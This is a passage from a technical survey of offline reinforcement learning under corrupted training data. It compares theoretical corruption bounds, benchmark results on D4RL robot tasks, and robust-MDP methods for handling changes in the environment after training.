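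Solving for $\|\Delta w\|_\Lambda$ gives an error of order $\sqrt L + \alpha\zeta$, where $L$ is the logarithm of the effective number of candidate functions. Without weights, the error is of order $\sqrt{L+\zeta}$. With $L = 10$ and $\zeta = 1{,}000$, the unweighted error is about 32, while the weighted error is about 6 if $\alpha = \sqrt L/\zeta$. The drawback of weighting is larger bonuses in directions with little data.

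For a linear MDP with $n$ episodes and a total reward of at most 1 per episode, the resulting bound on the gap is

$$\tilde O\Big(\frac{H d^{3/2}}{\sqrt n} + \frac{d\zeta}{n}\Big),$$

where the tilde means that the bound leaves out logarithmic factors. With 10 features, 20 steps and 10,000 episodes, the corruption part stays below the sampling part until $\zeta$ reaches about 6,300, out of a possible 200,000. The theorem assumes that the learner knows $\zeta$. If it does not, Ye and Yang suggest $\alpha$ of order $1/\sqrt n$, which in online versions of the method preserves the clean-data rate as long as $\zeta$ is at most of order $\sqrt n$.

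### Coverage or a weaker adversary?

Ye and Yang's bound is linear in the corruption, but unlike the $\sqrt\varepsilon$ bound, it assumes that the adversary acts during data collection and changes only rewards and next states. The weights depend only on the states and actions that the data collector actually encountered.

The explicit rate also needs a "well-explored" dataset. In a linear MDP, this means the smallest eigenvalue of the data's second-moment matrix is of order $1/d$, which is nearly the best possible uniform coverage. Under single-policy coverage, Ye and Yang prove a bound whose corruption term is $\zeta K/n$, where $K$ measures how well the weighted data cover the optimal policy. The weights depend on $\zeta$, so $K$ can grow with the corruption, and the term can then grow faster than linearly in $\zeta$.

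The stronger coverage condition produces the linear rate. Robust value iteration also has a linear rate under uniform coverage, even against an adversary that can rewrite entire records. Under single-policy coverage, an adversary that changes only rewards can force a loss of order $\sqrt\varepsilon$, as the example at the end of this section shows.

Ye, He and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Against Adversarial Corruption*, reach a similar result with a model-based learner, which is given the rewards and estimates the transition probabilities by weighted maximum likelihood. It then chooses the policy with the best worst-case return over all models that fit the data well enough. This approach doesn't require Bellman completeness, but it does require a class of models that contains the true one and whose probabilities differ from the true ones by at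 most a known factor.

Corruption can be measured by the relative change in transition probabilities. Let $C$ be the total of these changes at any one step of the episode. Raising a probability from 1% to 2% adds 1 to this total, while raising one from 50% to 51% adds only 0.02 if the remaining probability is also near 50%. The adversary cannot create transitions that were impossible before. Under uniform coverage, the corruption part of the suboptimality bound is of order $CH/(n\,\mathrm{Cov})$, where $\mathrm{Cov}$ is a coverage constant of order $1/d$ in the linear case. The lower bound is the same except that it lacks the factor $H$. As in Ye and Yang's work, the bound for single-policy coverage contains a coefficient that depends on the weights. If $C$ is unknown, the learner can set a tolerance in advance, but a higher tolerance weakens the guarantee, and the guarantee fails if the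 corruption exceeds the tolerance.

### More features than records

These sampling terms all grow with the number of features $d$, so they are not very informative when $d$ exceeds the number of records. If only $k$ of the features matter, as Tran and colleagues assume, a robust sparse regression method can replace the standard oracle.

With uniform coverage, value iteration needs no bonus, and this substitution works. The corruption term is $H^3k\sqrt\varepsilon/\xi$, with no explicit dependence on $d$. The square root appears despite uniform coverage because the best efficient sparse regression method the researchers knew of has an error of order $k\sqrt\varepsilon$, which they suspect is far from optimal. They limit each feature to between −1 and 1, rather than limiting the length of the whole vector, so $\xi$ can stay constant as $d$ grows. With this scaling, they give the corruption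 term of ordinary robust value iteration as $H^3\sqrt d\,\varepsilon/\xi$. The sparse bound is smaller only if $k < \sqrt{d\varepsilon}$, which requires more than 2,500 features when $k = 5$ and $\varepsilon = 1\%$.

Under single-policy coverage, value iteration needs a bonus at every state-action pair, and this is where sparsity causes trouble. The error in the weights involves at most $2k$ features, but the learner does not know which. To be safe, the bonus must use the worst set of $2k$ features at each pair separately:

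$$\Gamma_h(s,a) = \alpha_h \max_{|S|\le 2k}\|\phi_S(s,a)\|_{\hat\Sigma_h^{-1}},$$

where $\phi_S$ keeps only the features in $S$, $\hat\Sigma_h$ is the regularized second-moment matrix and $\alpha_h$ is the regression error. The actual error involves one set for all pairs, whereas the maximum can pick a different set at each.

Tran and colleagues illustrate the difference with features that are 0 or 1 with equal probability, where the average squared norm is only about twice as large for the worst set as for a fixed set. The problem is clearer with rarer features. Suppose there are 10,000 independent features, each 0 with probability 99% and otherwise 1 or −1, and $2k = 10$. The comparator and the log have the same distribution, so coverage is perfect. For a fixed set of ten features, the average norm is at most $\sqrt{10} \approx 3.2$. But a typical pair has about a hundred nonzero features,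 and choosing ten of them gives a norm of $\sqrt{10/0.01} \approx 32$. If the features become still rarer as $d$ grows, the bonus can grow as $\sqrt d$, the dependence that sparsity was supposed to remove.

Value iteration needs a bonus at every state-action pair because it picks its policy only after estimating the values. In an *actor-critic* method, the actor first proposes a policy, and the critic then evaluates it pessimistically. The critic chooses, from all sparse weight vectors consistent with the robust regressions, those that give the policy the lowest value in the initial state. The actor then raises the probability of actions with high estimated values, and the process repeats. The critic's estimate for a policy must be low overall but not at every pair, so the maximum over feature sets is no longer needed. The proof treats the critic's estimate as the exact value in a slightly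 different decision process and bounds the difference along the comparator's episodes.

The rate depends on the regression method. The statistically best one has a mean squared error of order $\varepsilon$, which leads to the bound of order $H^3\sqrt{k\kappa\varepsilon}$ from the previous section. But it has to search through sets of features, which is intractable in general. A method that runs in polynomial time has a mean squared error of order $\sqrt\varepsilon$. Taking the square root turns this into $\varepsilon^{1/4}$, so the gap is of order

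$$H^3\sqrt{k\kappa}\;\varepsilon^{1/4}.$$

The paper's introduction gives the better rate, $\varepsilon^{1/2}$, for both methods, but its proposition and theorem for the efficient method both give $\varepsilon^{1/4}$. With $\varepsilon = 1\%$, the factor is then 0.32 instead of 0.1, and halving the corruption part of the bound requires reducing forgeries by a factor of 16 instead of four. Adding clean data also lowers the bound slowly, because the sampling part falls only as $N^{-1/4}$ with either method.

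Even with the efficient regression method, the complete algorithm isn't known to run in polynomial time. The critic still searches for weight vectors with at most $k$ nonzero entries. Dropping that condition would make the search easier but could bring back a factor of $\sqrt{\kappa d}$.

### Games with two or more players

In a two-player zero-sum game, data from equilibrium play alone isn't enough to tell whether a player could gain by switching strategies. Nika and colleagues therefore require the data to cover an equilibrium and every strategy pair in which only one player departs from it. Their algorithm uses robust regression to compute a lower estimate of the action values for one player and an upper estimate for the other, and solves a small game at each state.

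The rates resemble those for a single learner. With uniform coverage, the corruption term is $H^2d\varepsilon$. If coverage holds only in the clean data, and only for the equilibrium and one-player deviations from it, the term is of order $H^2d\sqrt{\varepsilon/c}$, where the coverage constant $c$ corresponds to $1/\kappa$.

For preference data from games with any number of players, Nika and colleagues prove error bounds that grow nearly linearly with $\varepsilon$ under uniform coverage and as $\sqrt\varepsilon$ under the weaker condition, with an additional factor for the number of players. Computing an equilibrium is intractable in general, so they also give a faster algorithm for a weaker kind of equilibrium in which players may coordinate through shared random recommendations. For preference data with a single learner, *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*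 (2024) uses robust value iteration as a component.

### The rates on a common scale

The table assumes that the reward at each step is between 0 and 1, so an episode can earn up to $H$. Ye and Yang limit the whole episode's reward to 1. On the table's scale, a share $\varepsilon$ of forged records can make $\zeta$ as large as $\varepsilon nH^2$. The entry for the model-based algorithm assumes that a share $\varepsilon$ of the transitions at each step changes by a relative amount of 1. The table omits constants, logarithmic factors and sampling terms, and assumes that the reward noise is at most of order $H$. Uniform coverage means that $\xi$ is of order $1/d$, except in the sparse case.

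| Algorithm | Coverage | What the adversary alters | Corruption term | Must know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust value iteration (Zhang and colleagues) | Uniform | Any records | $H^3d\varepsilon$ | Depends on the regression method |
| The same, with a bonus | One policy | Any records | $H^2d\sqrt{\kappa\varepsilon}$ | $\varepsilon$ |
| Uncertainty weighting (Ye and Yang) | Uniform | Rewards and next states, during collection | $H^2d\varepsilon$ | $\zeta$ |
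| Model-based weighting (Ye and colleagues) | Uniform | Transitions, during collection | $H^2d\varepsilon$ | $C$, the rewards and a limit on probability ratios |
| Sparse value iteration (Tran and colleagues) | Uniform | Whole trajectories | $H^3k\sqrt\varepsilon/\xi$ | Depends on the regression method |
| Sparse actor-critic, best regression | One policy | Whole trajectories | $H^3\sqrt{k\kappa\varepsilon}$ | $\varepsilon$, $k$ |
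| Sparse actor-critic, efficient regression | One policy | Whole trajectories | $H^3\sqrt{k\kappa}\,\varepsilon^{1/4}$ | $\varepsilon$, $k$ |
| Two-player value iteration (Nika and colleagues) | Uniform | Any records | $H^2d\varepsilon$ | Depends on the regression method |
| The same, with a bonus | Equilibrium and one-player departures | Any records | $H^2d\sqrt{\varepsilon/c}$ | $\varepsilon$ |

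### Whether the square root is necessary

Zhang and colleagues left open whether a linear rate is possible under partial coverage and suggested it would require a tighter bonus. None of the papers in the table proves a lower bound of order $\sqrt\varepsilon$, but the answer depends on whether actions share features.

In the tabular case, the square root is avoidable, at least if states and actions are genuine. The linear bonus $H\varepsilon/\nu(s,a)$ then covers the whole effect of corruption. Apart from sampling error, the gap to a comparator $\tilde\pi$ is at most

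$$2H\sum_{s,a} d^{\tilde\pi}(s,a)\,\frac{H\varepsilon}{\nu(s,a)} \;\le\; 2H^2d\kappa\varepsilon,$$

because each of the $d$ ratios $d^{\tilde\pi}/\nu$ is at most $\kappa$.

A one-step example shows that no algorithm can match this in a general linear MDP. Suppose 99% of the records have the feature vector $e_1$, 1% have $e_2$, and $\varepsilon$ is 1%. The records with $e_2$ come from a state that never occurs in deployment. In deployment, the learner chooses between an action with features $e_1$ and a mixed action with features $0.9\,e_1 + 0.1\,e_2$. The reward for $e_1$ is 0.5, and the reward for $e_2$ is either 0 or 1, so by linearity the mixed action is worth either 0.45 or 0.55.

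The adversary can set essentially all the rewards for $e_2$ to 0, which makes the log look the same in both cases. Whichever action the learner chooses, it loses 0.05 in one of them, even if it knows $\varepsilon$ and has unlimited data. Yet the mixed action is well covered, with

$$\kappa = \frac{0.9^2}{0.99} + \frac{0.1^2}{0.01} \approx 1.8 .$$

If the mixed action has weight $b$ on $e_2$ and the log contains $e_2$ with probability $\varepsilon$, the loss is $b/2$ and $\kappa$ is at most $1 + b^2/\varepsilon$. Setting $b = \sqrt\varepsilon$ gives a loss of $\sqrt\varepsilon/2$ with $\kappa$ below 2. Reducing the forgeries a hundredfold, from 1% to 0.01%, then reduces the loss only tenfold, from 0.05 to 0.005. For larger $b$, the loss can also grow as $\sqrt{\kappa\varepsilon}$, as in the upper bound.

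This is consistent with the tabular result. A policy that took the action with features $e_2$ itself 10% of the time would have $\kappa = 10$. The mixed action has a much smaller $\kappa$ because $\kappa$ compares squared errors, and an error of 1 in the weight of $e_2$ changes the mixed action's predicted value by 0.1, or 0.01 when squared.

The example also conflicts with two linear rates that Nika and colleagues state for games under partial coverage. One rate assumes that states and actions are genuine, and the other that no feature vector is close to zero. The example satisfies both assumptions, and results for games apply to it because an ordinary decision process is a game in which one player has only one action. So neither rate can hold against an adversary that chooses which records to alter. The rate for genuine states and actions would be plausible if the altered records were a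 random sample, since only about 1% of the rewards for $e_2$ would then be false.

Uncertainty weighting is consistent with the example. Up to logarithmic factors, the weights reduce all the records of $e_2$ to the equivalent of one or two records, and the coverage coefficient $K$ for the mixed action with $b = \sqrt\varepsilon$ is about $0.6/\sqrt\varepsilon$. Multiplying by $\zeta/n = \varepsilon$ gives a corruption term of about $0.6\sqrt\varepsilon$.

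The square root is therefore necessary in linear MDPs for guarantees that depend on coverage only through $\kappa$. It is still unclear how much of the additional factor $H^2d$ in the upper bound is necessary. It is also unclear which conditions on the features, weaker than uniform coverage or a separate feature for every state-action pair, would allow a linear rate.

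## Experiments with corrupted training data

The bounds so far apply mainly to linear models. For neural networks, researchers measure the effect of corruption directly by corrupting a standard dataset, training a policy on it and running the policy in the uncorrupted environment. Policies that imitate the better logged actions usually lose less performance than policies that search for the action with the highest estimated value. However, the attacks in these experiments are much weaker than the worst case, so the results are weak evidence of whether the loss grows like $\varepsilon$ or $\sqrt\varepsilon$.

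### The usual design

Most experiments use D4RL, a public collection of datasets for offline reinforcement learning. In the most common tasks, simulated robots learn to run (HalfCheetah), walk (Walker2d) or hop (Hopper). The "medium-replay" datasets for these tasks contain the data an online learner collected during training, so they include a lot of poor behavior.

Yang, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning under Diverse Data Corruption*, set the pattern for later work. They pick 30% of the records at random and alter one element in each:

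| Element | Random attack | Adversarial attack |
|---|---|---|
| State, action or next state | Add noise of up to one standard deviation to each coordinate | Within the same limits, search for the change that a separately trained agent values least |
| Reward | Replace it with a random number between −30 and 30 | Reverse its sign |

The score is 0 for a random policy and 100 for an expert:

$$\text{score} = 100 \times \frac{\text{return} - \text{random policy's return}}{\text{expert's return} - \text{random policy's return}}.$$

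On this scale, the suboptimality gap to the expert is 100 minus the score. Part of that gap would exist even with clean data, so the effect of corruption is the score after clean training minus the score after corrupted training.

Later papers kept this design. *Enhancing Robustness of Offline Reinforcement Learning Under Data Corruption via Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2025) also corrupts 30% of the data, and *Robust Policy Expansion for Offline-to-Online RL under Diverse Data Corruption* (2025) extends the attacks to policies that continue to learn in the environment.

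### Uncertainty weighting with neural networks

Ye and Yang tested a practical version of their uncertainty weighting by adding it to Model Standard-deviation Gradients (MSG), a pessimistic method that trains ten networks to estimate action values. MSG's policy maximizes the networks' average estimate minus a multiple of their standard deviation. The weighted version, UWMSG, divides each record's squared error by $\sigma^2$, where $\sigma$ is the networks' standard deviation for that record times a tuned factor, kept between 1 and 10.

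The attacks altered rewards or next states in 10% to 30% of the records. Over twelve combinations of robot and attack, the average return was 2,212.8 for UWMSG and 1,083.6 for MSG. The reported improvement of 104% is relative to MSG trained on the same corrupted data. Because the averages use raw returns, HalfCheetah, the robot with the largest returns, accounts for about two-thirds of the difference. On Hopper alone, the improvement is 29%.

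UWMSG's weights, unlike those in the theory, depend on the disagreement among networks that learn from the corrupted rewards and next states. An attacker can therefore influence the weights, a case the theorem does not cover.

### Why implicit Q-learning was resilient

Yang and colleagues compared several algorithms on the three robots. The table gives average scores, with the average percentage drop from clean training in parentheses. EDAC is another pessimistic method that uses many value networks.

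| Algorithm | Random attacks | Adversarial attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Behavior cloning | 23.7 (0.4%) | 20.5 (13%) |
| EDAC | 23.5 (69%) | 21.7 (71%) |
| MSG | 17.0 (62%) | 13.7 (70%) |
| Conservative Q-Learning | 35.5 (42%) | 26.6 (67%) |
| Implicit Q-learning (IQL) | 43.6 (31%) | 33.1 (46%) |
| Robust IQL (RIQL) | 60.0 (17%) | 56.2 (22%) |

Behavior cloning loses little because it ignores rewards and next states, but its score is low even with clean data.

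IQL first estimates values using only logged actions. It then fits the policy by weighted imitation, maximizing the average over the log of

$$e^{3A(s,a)}\,\log\pi(a\mid s),$$

where the advantage $A(s,a)$ is the estimated value of the action minus that of the state. An action whose advantage is 0.5 higher gets about 4.5 times the weight.

Yang and colleagues changed IQL's steps one at a time to find out which makes it resilient, testing on Hopper and Walker2d with 10% corruption of every data element. When they kept IQL's value estimates but trained the policy to maximize them, the return fell almost to zero, below that of behavior cloning. Replacing the value estimation while keeping weighted imitation did much less harm. They concluded that weighted imitation is the main source of resilience. A likely reason is that a maximizing policy can move to any action whose value the networks overestimate,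 while weighted imitation stays close to logged actions.

IQL still failed when next states were false, scoring 1.3 on Hopper. False next states produce occasional extreme regression targets, and squared error gives those targets a great deal of influence. RIQL instead uses the Huber loss, which grows only linearly for large errors:

$$\ell(x) = \begin{cases} x^2/(2k) & \text{if } |x| \le k,\\ |x| - k/2 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

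With $k = 1$, an error of 100 costs 99.5 instead of 5,000.

IQL also takes the lower of two value estimates. This usually helps, because corrupted records tend to have more uncertain values and so receive less weight. But when the next states are false, taking the lower estimate keeps pushing the estimates down until they diverge. RIQL trains three or five networks and uses a chosen quantile of their estimates, so the penalty for uncertainty can be adjusted. It also rescales the states. With these changes, the score on Hopper with random next-state corruption rises from 1.3 to 51.5.

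In the same setting, UWMSG scored 34.0 on average under random attacks and 20.0 under adversarial ones. It improved on MSG in both cases, but under adversarial attacks it was no better than behavior cloning. RIQL also had the highest score on AntMaze, where a simulated four-legged robot gets a reward only for reaching a goal in a maze. With 20% random corruption, RIQL averaged 34.5, compared with 19.4 for IQL and zero for behavior cloning and EDAC.

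### Smaller datasets change the ranking

Xu, Yang and colleagues (2024) repeated the comparison with less data in *Tackling Data Corruption in Offline Reinforcement Learning via Sequence Modeling*. They kept 10% of the episodes for the three robots and 1% for Adroit, a set of tasks for a simulated robot hand, and added datasets from a kitchen simulation, which were already small. They included the Decision Transformer, which predicts the next action from recent states and actions and the total reward still to come, as a language model predicts the next word. It does not estimate action values.

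| Algorithm | Full datasets, random | Small datasets, random | Small datasets, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavior cloning | 23.7 | 31.1 | 25.5 |
| UWMSG | 34.0 | 3.5 | 4.4 |
| RIQL | 60.0 | 29.3 | 30.1 |
| Decision Transformer | 46.0 | 45.1 | 41.7 |
| Robust Decision Transformer | not tested | 57.8 | 54.3 |

The first column comes from Yang and colleagues and covers different tasks, so results are comparable only within a column. RIQL scores 14 points higher than the Decision Transformer on the full datasets but about 16 points lower on the small ones with random corruption, where it also scores below behavior cloning.

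Unlike the original, the Robust Decision Transformer randomly drops parts of the network's internal representation during training, gives less weight to records it predicts badly, and replaces actions and rewards that differ too much from its predictions. Part of sequence models' advantage comes from their architecture. When Xu and colleagues gave RIQL's policy a transformer, its scores rose considerably, especially on Adroit, but stayed below the Robust Decision Transformer's.

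### Corrupting every element and repairing the data

Attacks on several elements at once do more damage. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-based Offline Variational Bayesian Reinforcement Learning for Robustness under Diverse Data Corruptions*, corrupted states, actions, rewards and next states together, each at a rate of 30%. If the affected records are drawn separately for each element, about 76% of records contain at least one change. RIQL scored 20.3 on average, not far above behavior cloning at 16.0. Their Bayesian method, TRACER, scored 24.5. It estimates a probability distribution over action values and gives less weight to records where that distribution is wide.

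With one corrupted element, TRACER led only slightly, by 61.1 to 60.0 under random attacks and 58.1 to 56.2 under adversarial ones. A one-point lead means little here, since the two papers report different average scores for UWMSG, 34.0 and 27.5, under the same random attacks.

Another approach is to repair the dataset before training. *ADG* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses two diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from data. The first estimates how much noise each record contains and flags the noisiest. The second learns from the remaining records and reconstructs the flagged ones from the steps before and after them. Any offline algorithm can then use the repaired dataset. The table shows average scores before and after repair on twelve datasets, half of them reduced in size. "All elements" means states, actions and rewards.

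| Algorithm | States, random | States, adversarial | All elements, random | All elements, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative Q-Learning | 10.6 → 15.4 | 12.2 → 14.0 | 0.9 → 10.2 | 0.8 → 9.5 |
| IQL | 24.9 → 37.4 | 32.2 → 37.9 | 19.0 → 34.0 | 33.6 → 42.0 |
| RIQL | 24.7 → 40.2 | 31.1 → 39.4 | 22.9 → 37.0 | 27.5 → 39.4 |
| Decision Transformer | 45.0 → 58.3 | 46.2 → 60.4 | 32.7 → 41.0 | 47.8 → 54.1 |
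| Robust Decision Transformer | 51.9 → 57.8 | 51.3 → 57.6 | 51.8 → 55.7 | 41.7 → 49.3 |

Repairing the data raised every average. Before repair, RIQL did no better than ordinary IQL in three of the four settings, so its earlier advantage did not hold on these datasets and attacks. One difference is that these datasets store each state only once, so corrupting a state also corrupts the next state in the preceding record. The plain Decision Transformer with repaired data beat the robust version without repair in three settings, but scored about 11 points lower when random noise affected all elements.

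Liu and colleagues deleted exactly the corrupted records, but this did not restore the performance achieved with clean data. The deletions leave gaps in the episodes, which reduce the performance of sequence models especially. Repairing the records depends on false records looking noisy, so it would not help in the earlier example of one log with two explanations.

### How far the attacks are from the worst case

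Both reward attacks corrupt randomly chosen records, so on average they only scale the rewards. If 30% of the rewards become random numbers with mean zero, the average recorded reward for every state-action pair is 0.7 times the true one. If 30% change sign, it is $0.7 - 0.3 = 0.4$ times the true one. Multiplying all rewards by the same positive number does not change which policy is best, so a learner with unlimited data could still find it. The harm comes from the extra noise in a limited dataset.

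The adversary in the lower bound of order $dH\varepsilon$ instead targets one useful state-action pair. When $\varepsilon$ is 30%, that bound reaches the largest possible loss, up to a constant, with only four features. Yet RIQL kept on average 83% of its clean score under random attacks and 78% under adversarial ones. This does not contradict the theorem, because a benchmark attacker could have done much more damage with the same budget, for example by falsifying every record from the best 30% of episodes.

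The adversarial attacks on states, actions and next states also choose records at random. They optimize only the change to each record, against a separately trained agent instead of the learner under attack. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, these attacks usually did more damage than random noise. But in Liu and colleagues' experiments, the average score before repair was higher under adversarial attacks than under random ones in seven of ten comparisons. For IQL with all elements corrupted, it was 33.6 under adversarial attacks and 19.0 under random ones.

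### What the results imply about the predicted rates

Raising the corrupted share $\varepsilon$ from 10% to 30% triples the loss if the loss is proportional to $\varepsilon$, but multiplies it by only about 1.7 if it is proportional to $\sqrt\varepsilon$. Yang and colleagues tested shares of 0%, 10%, 30% and 50% on Walker2d, where EDAC and MSG were already highly sensitive to 10% corruption of states, rewards or next states. A score near zero has little room to fall, so a flattening curve is not evidence for square-root growth. A better test would use much smaller shares, but the losses might then be hard to distinguish from the variation between training runs, which is often 5 to 20 points.

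The size of the changes can matter as well as their number. When Yang and colleagues doubled the size of the random changes, RIQL's average score on Walker2d and Hopper barely changed, from 70.5 to 71.6. Doubling the size of the adversarial changes lowered it from 66.0 to 46.6. The contamination fraction $\varepsilon$ is the same in all four cases, so it cannot explain the difference. The cumulative corruption $\zeta$ increases with the size of the changes, but this had no visible effect when the changes were random.

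Yang and colleagues also prove a square-root bound for IQL. Its corruption part is

$$\frac{2R}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{M\zeta}{N}},$$

where $R$ limits the size of a reward, $\gamma$ is the discount factor, $M \ge 1$ measures coverage, and $\zeta$ here also includes distortions of the action frequencies. With $\gamma = 0.99$, as in the experiments, this part exceeds the largest possible gap once $M\zeta/N$ is above 0.0001. The bound is therefore vacuous unless the average corruption per record is tiny. The comparator is the policy IQL would learn from clean data, and the proof assumes that the learner already has the optimal value function. It therefore leaves out errors in the value estimates, which are what the Huber loss is meant to reduce.

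Xu and colleagues found that corruption does more harm when data is scarce. They reduced the data by keeping a random 10% of the episodes, which increases the sampling error but leaves the data distribution $\nu$ unchanged, so the experiment does not test coverage. The result is consistent with these attacks acting mostly as extra noise, which more data would average out.

Yang and colleagues' "medium-expert" datasets come closer to testing the effect of coverage because half of each consists of expert demonstrations. Under random attacks, RIQL averaged 95.3 on these datasets and 60.0 on the medium-replay datasets, while behavior cloning averaged 69.3 and 23.7. Two pessimistic methods scored lower on the medium-expert datasets than on medium-replay, EDAC by 19.4 to 23.5 and MSG by 7.6 to 17.0, although better coverage of a good policy should help such methods too. These averages do not isolate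 how coverage affects robustness to corruption, since scores with clean data also differ between the two kinds of dataset.

EDAC and MSG did badly under corruption, but this is not a failure of pessimism in general. The theory requires a larger penalty to account for corruption, and neither method enlarges its penalty this way. Networks trained on the same false records may also produce similar wrong values, which makes the penalty small where it should be large. RIQL is pessimistic too, since it uses a low quantile of its value estimates, and the lowest quantile tested worked best when every element was corrupted. The other pessimistic methods also won some individual comparisons. With random changes to actions, for example, EDAC scored 100.8 on Hopper and RIQL scored 90.6.

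None of the main robust methods here takes $\varepsilon$ as an input, but they have settings that play a similar role. Ye and Yang tune the parameter that should depend on $\zeta$, and they choose UWMSG's weighting factor from five values separately for each robot and attack. RIQL has 24 combinations of settings, and the best one depends on which element is corrupted. Tuning in the clean simulator, as is common in these benchmarks, gives the learner trustworthy new samples. The impossibility result for unknown $\varepsilon$ assumes the learner has no such samples. With only a corrupted log, one would have to choose the settings without knowing which elements are corrupted or how many records are affected.

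## Guarantees when the environment changes after training

The experiments above corrupted the records but tested each policy in the original environment. Here, every record is accurate, but the transitions or rewards change before deployment, as when the café's machine moves to a town with harder water. The loss then depends on the size of the change.

### How far the return can move

Let $P$ and $P'$ be the transition probabilities in training and in deployment. The *total variation* distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. If the probability that a clean machine stays clean after an hour of serving is 0.5 in training and 0.2 in deployment, the distance is 0.3.

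Suppose this distance is at most $\beta$ for every state-action pair and step. To compare a policy's returns in the two environments, we can use a chain of hybrid environments. Let $J_t$ be the policy's return if the first $t$ transitions follow $P'$ and the rest follow $P$. Then $J_0$ is the training return and $J_H$ the deployment return. Neighboring hybrids differ in a single transition:

$$J_{h-1} - J_h = \mathbb{E}_{\pi,P'}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim P_h}\big[V_{h+1}^\pi(s')\big] - \mathbb{E}_{s'\sim P'_h}\big[V_{h+1}^\pi(s')\big]\Big],$$

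where $V^\pi$ is the value function in the training environment. With rewards between 0 and 1, $V_{h+1}^\pi$ lies between 0 and $H-h$, so moving a probability of $\beta$ changes its average by at most $(H-h)\beta$. Adding up the steps gives the *simulation lemma*:

$$\big|J_0 - J_H\big| \;\le\; \beta\sum_{h=1}^{H}(H-h) \;=\; \frac{H(H-1)}{2}\,\beta .$$

If the expected reward at each step also changes by up to $b$, the bound increases by $Hb$.

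For $H = 20$ and $\beta = 0.01$, the bound is 1.9 out of a possible return of 20, which is nearly tight. Suppose a machine earns 1 per step while it works and never breaks in training, but breaks for good with probability 1% per step in deployment. Its expected return drops by 1.8, from 20 to 18.2.

In the café, harder water gives $\beta = 0.3$ and a bound of 0.9, but the best policy loses 0.23. The change affects only one state-action pair, and this policy loses only 0.6 from a clogged machine in the second hour, because the barista can rinse it.

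### From a training gap to a deployment gap

The suboptimality gap compares two policies, and a change in the environment can lower the learned policy's return while raising the comparator's. Applying the lemma to both gives

$$\mathrm{SubOpt}_{P'}(\hat\pi,\tilde\pi) \;\le\; \mathrm{SubOpt}_{P}(\hat\pi,\tilde\pi) + H(H-1)\beta .$$

With $H = 20$ and $\beta = 0.01$, a guarantee that the gap is at most 0.5 in training becomes a guarantee that it is at most 4.3 in deployment. If the training guarantee is relative to the optimal policy, the deployment bound also holds against the best policy for the new environment, because the learned policy's training gap to any other policy is no larger than its gap to the optimal one. The added term alone makes the bound vacuous once $\beta$ exceeds $1/(H-1)$, about 5% for 20 steps and 1% for 100.

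A policy's return can fall without any change in its gap. With harder water, the café's best policy has a lower return but is still optimal, so its gap stays at zero. The return of always serving falls further, from 2.0 to 1.59, and its gap grows from 0.3 to 0.48.

### Planning for a set of environments

The lemma applies to a given policy, whereas a *robust MDP* is a framework for choosing a policy that accounts for possible changes in the environment. Iyengar and, separately, Nilim and El Ghaoui introduced this framework in 2005. It defines an uncertainty set of environments around the training environment, which is called the *nominal* environment. For each state-action pair, the set $\mathcal U(s,a)$ contains every next-state distribution within a radius $\beta$ of the nominal distribution. A policy's *worst-case value* is its lowest return over all environments in the uncertainty set.

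The set is *rectangular* if the distribution at one pair places no restriction on the distributions at others. One can then find the worst case one step at a time, with the robust Bellman equation:

$$Q_h(s,a) = r_h(s,a) + \min_{P \in\, \mathcal U(s,a)} \mathbb{E}_{s'\sim P}\big[V_{h+1}(s')\big], \qquad V_h(s) = \max_a Q_h(s,a).$$

Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, relates this problem to a two-player game, in which an opponent picks the transitions.

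Rectangularity can make the worst case too pessimistic. In one of Grand-Clément's examples, the first action leads to a good state with probability $p$ and the second with probability $1-p$. Suppose we know only that $p$ is between 0.3 and 0.7. Choosing between the actions by a coin flip reaches the good state half of the time, whatever $p$ is. But a set that is rectangular over state-action pairs allows both actions to have a probability of 0.3 at once, which no value of $p$ permits. Under that set, the highest probability of reaching the good state that any policy can guarantee is 0.3.

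### One state-action pair by hand

In the nominal environment, serving from a clean machine in the café's second hour is worth 1.6. In the last hour, a clean machine is worth 1 and a clogged one 0.2. With a total variation radius of 0.1, the worst change moves 0.1 of probability from clean to clogged, which lowers the value of serving to $1 + 0.4 \times 1 + 0.6 \times 0.2 = 1.52$.

Other measures of distance allow different shifts for the same radius. The $\chi^2$ divergence sums $(P-P^\circ)^2/P^\circ$ over next states, where $P^\circ$ is the nominal probability. A shift of $x$ here gives a divergence of $4x^2$, so a radius of 0.1 allows a shift of 0.16. With the same radius, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence allows a shift of 0.22.

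| Measure, radius 0.1 | Clean after serving (nominal 50%) | Worst-case value of serving | Clean after rinsing (nominal 100%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 40% | 1.52 | 90% |
| $\chi^2$ | 34% | 1.47 | 100% |
| KL | 28% | 1.42 | 100% |

The $\chi^2$ and KL divergences are both infinite if the new distribution gives positive probability to a next state that has zero probability in the nominal environment. A $\chi^2$ or KL set of any finite radius therefore excludes new kinds of failure, such as rinsing that no longer works.

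Working backwards through the whole shift with total variation gives a worst-case return of 2.16, compared with 2.3 in the nominal environment, and the best policy is the same in both cases.

In this setting, the *robust gap* is the best achievable worst-case value minus the learned policy's worst-case value. If the robust gap in the café is at most 0.1, the learned policy earns at least 2.06 in every environment in the set. This does not bound how much less it earns than the best policy for the environment that actually occurs.

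### Learning a robust policy from a log

The log contains transitions from the nominal environment only, but the robust Bellman equation needs an average under the worst one. For total variation, an equivalent formula avoids this problem:

$$\min_{P\in\,\mathcal U(s,a)} \mathbb{E}_P[V(s')] \;=\; \max_{\alpha}\Big\{\mathbb{E}_{P^\circ}\big[\min(V(s'),\alpha)\big] - \beta\,(\alpha - V_{\min})\Big\},$$

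where $\alpha$ ranges between the smallest and largest values of $V$, and $V_{\min}$ is the smallest. For the café pair, the best $\alpha$ is 1, which gives $0.6 - 0.1 \times 0.8 = 0.52$, as before. The average is now over nominal transitions, so the learner can estimate it from the log.

Panaganti, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Offline Data*, use a formula of this kind for large state spaces. Their algorithm alternates between fitting a function that supplies $\alpha$ for each state-action pair and fitting the action values by regression. If both function classes are rich enough, the sampling part of the robust gap is of order

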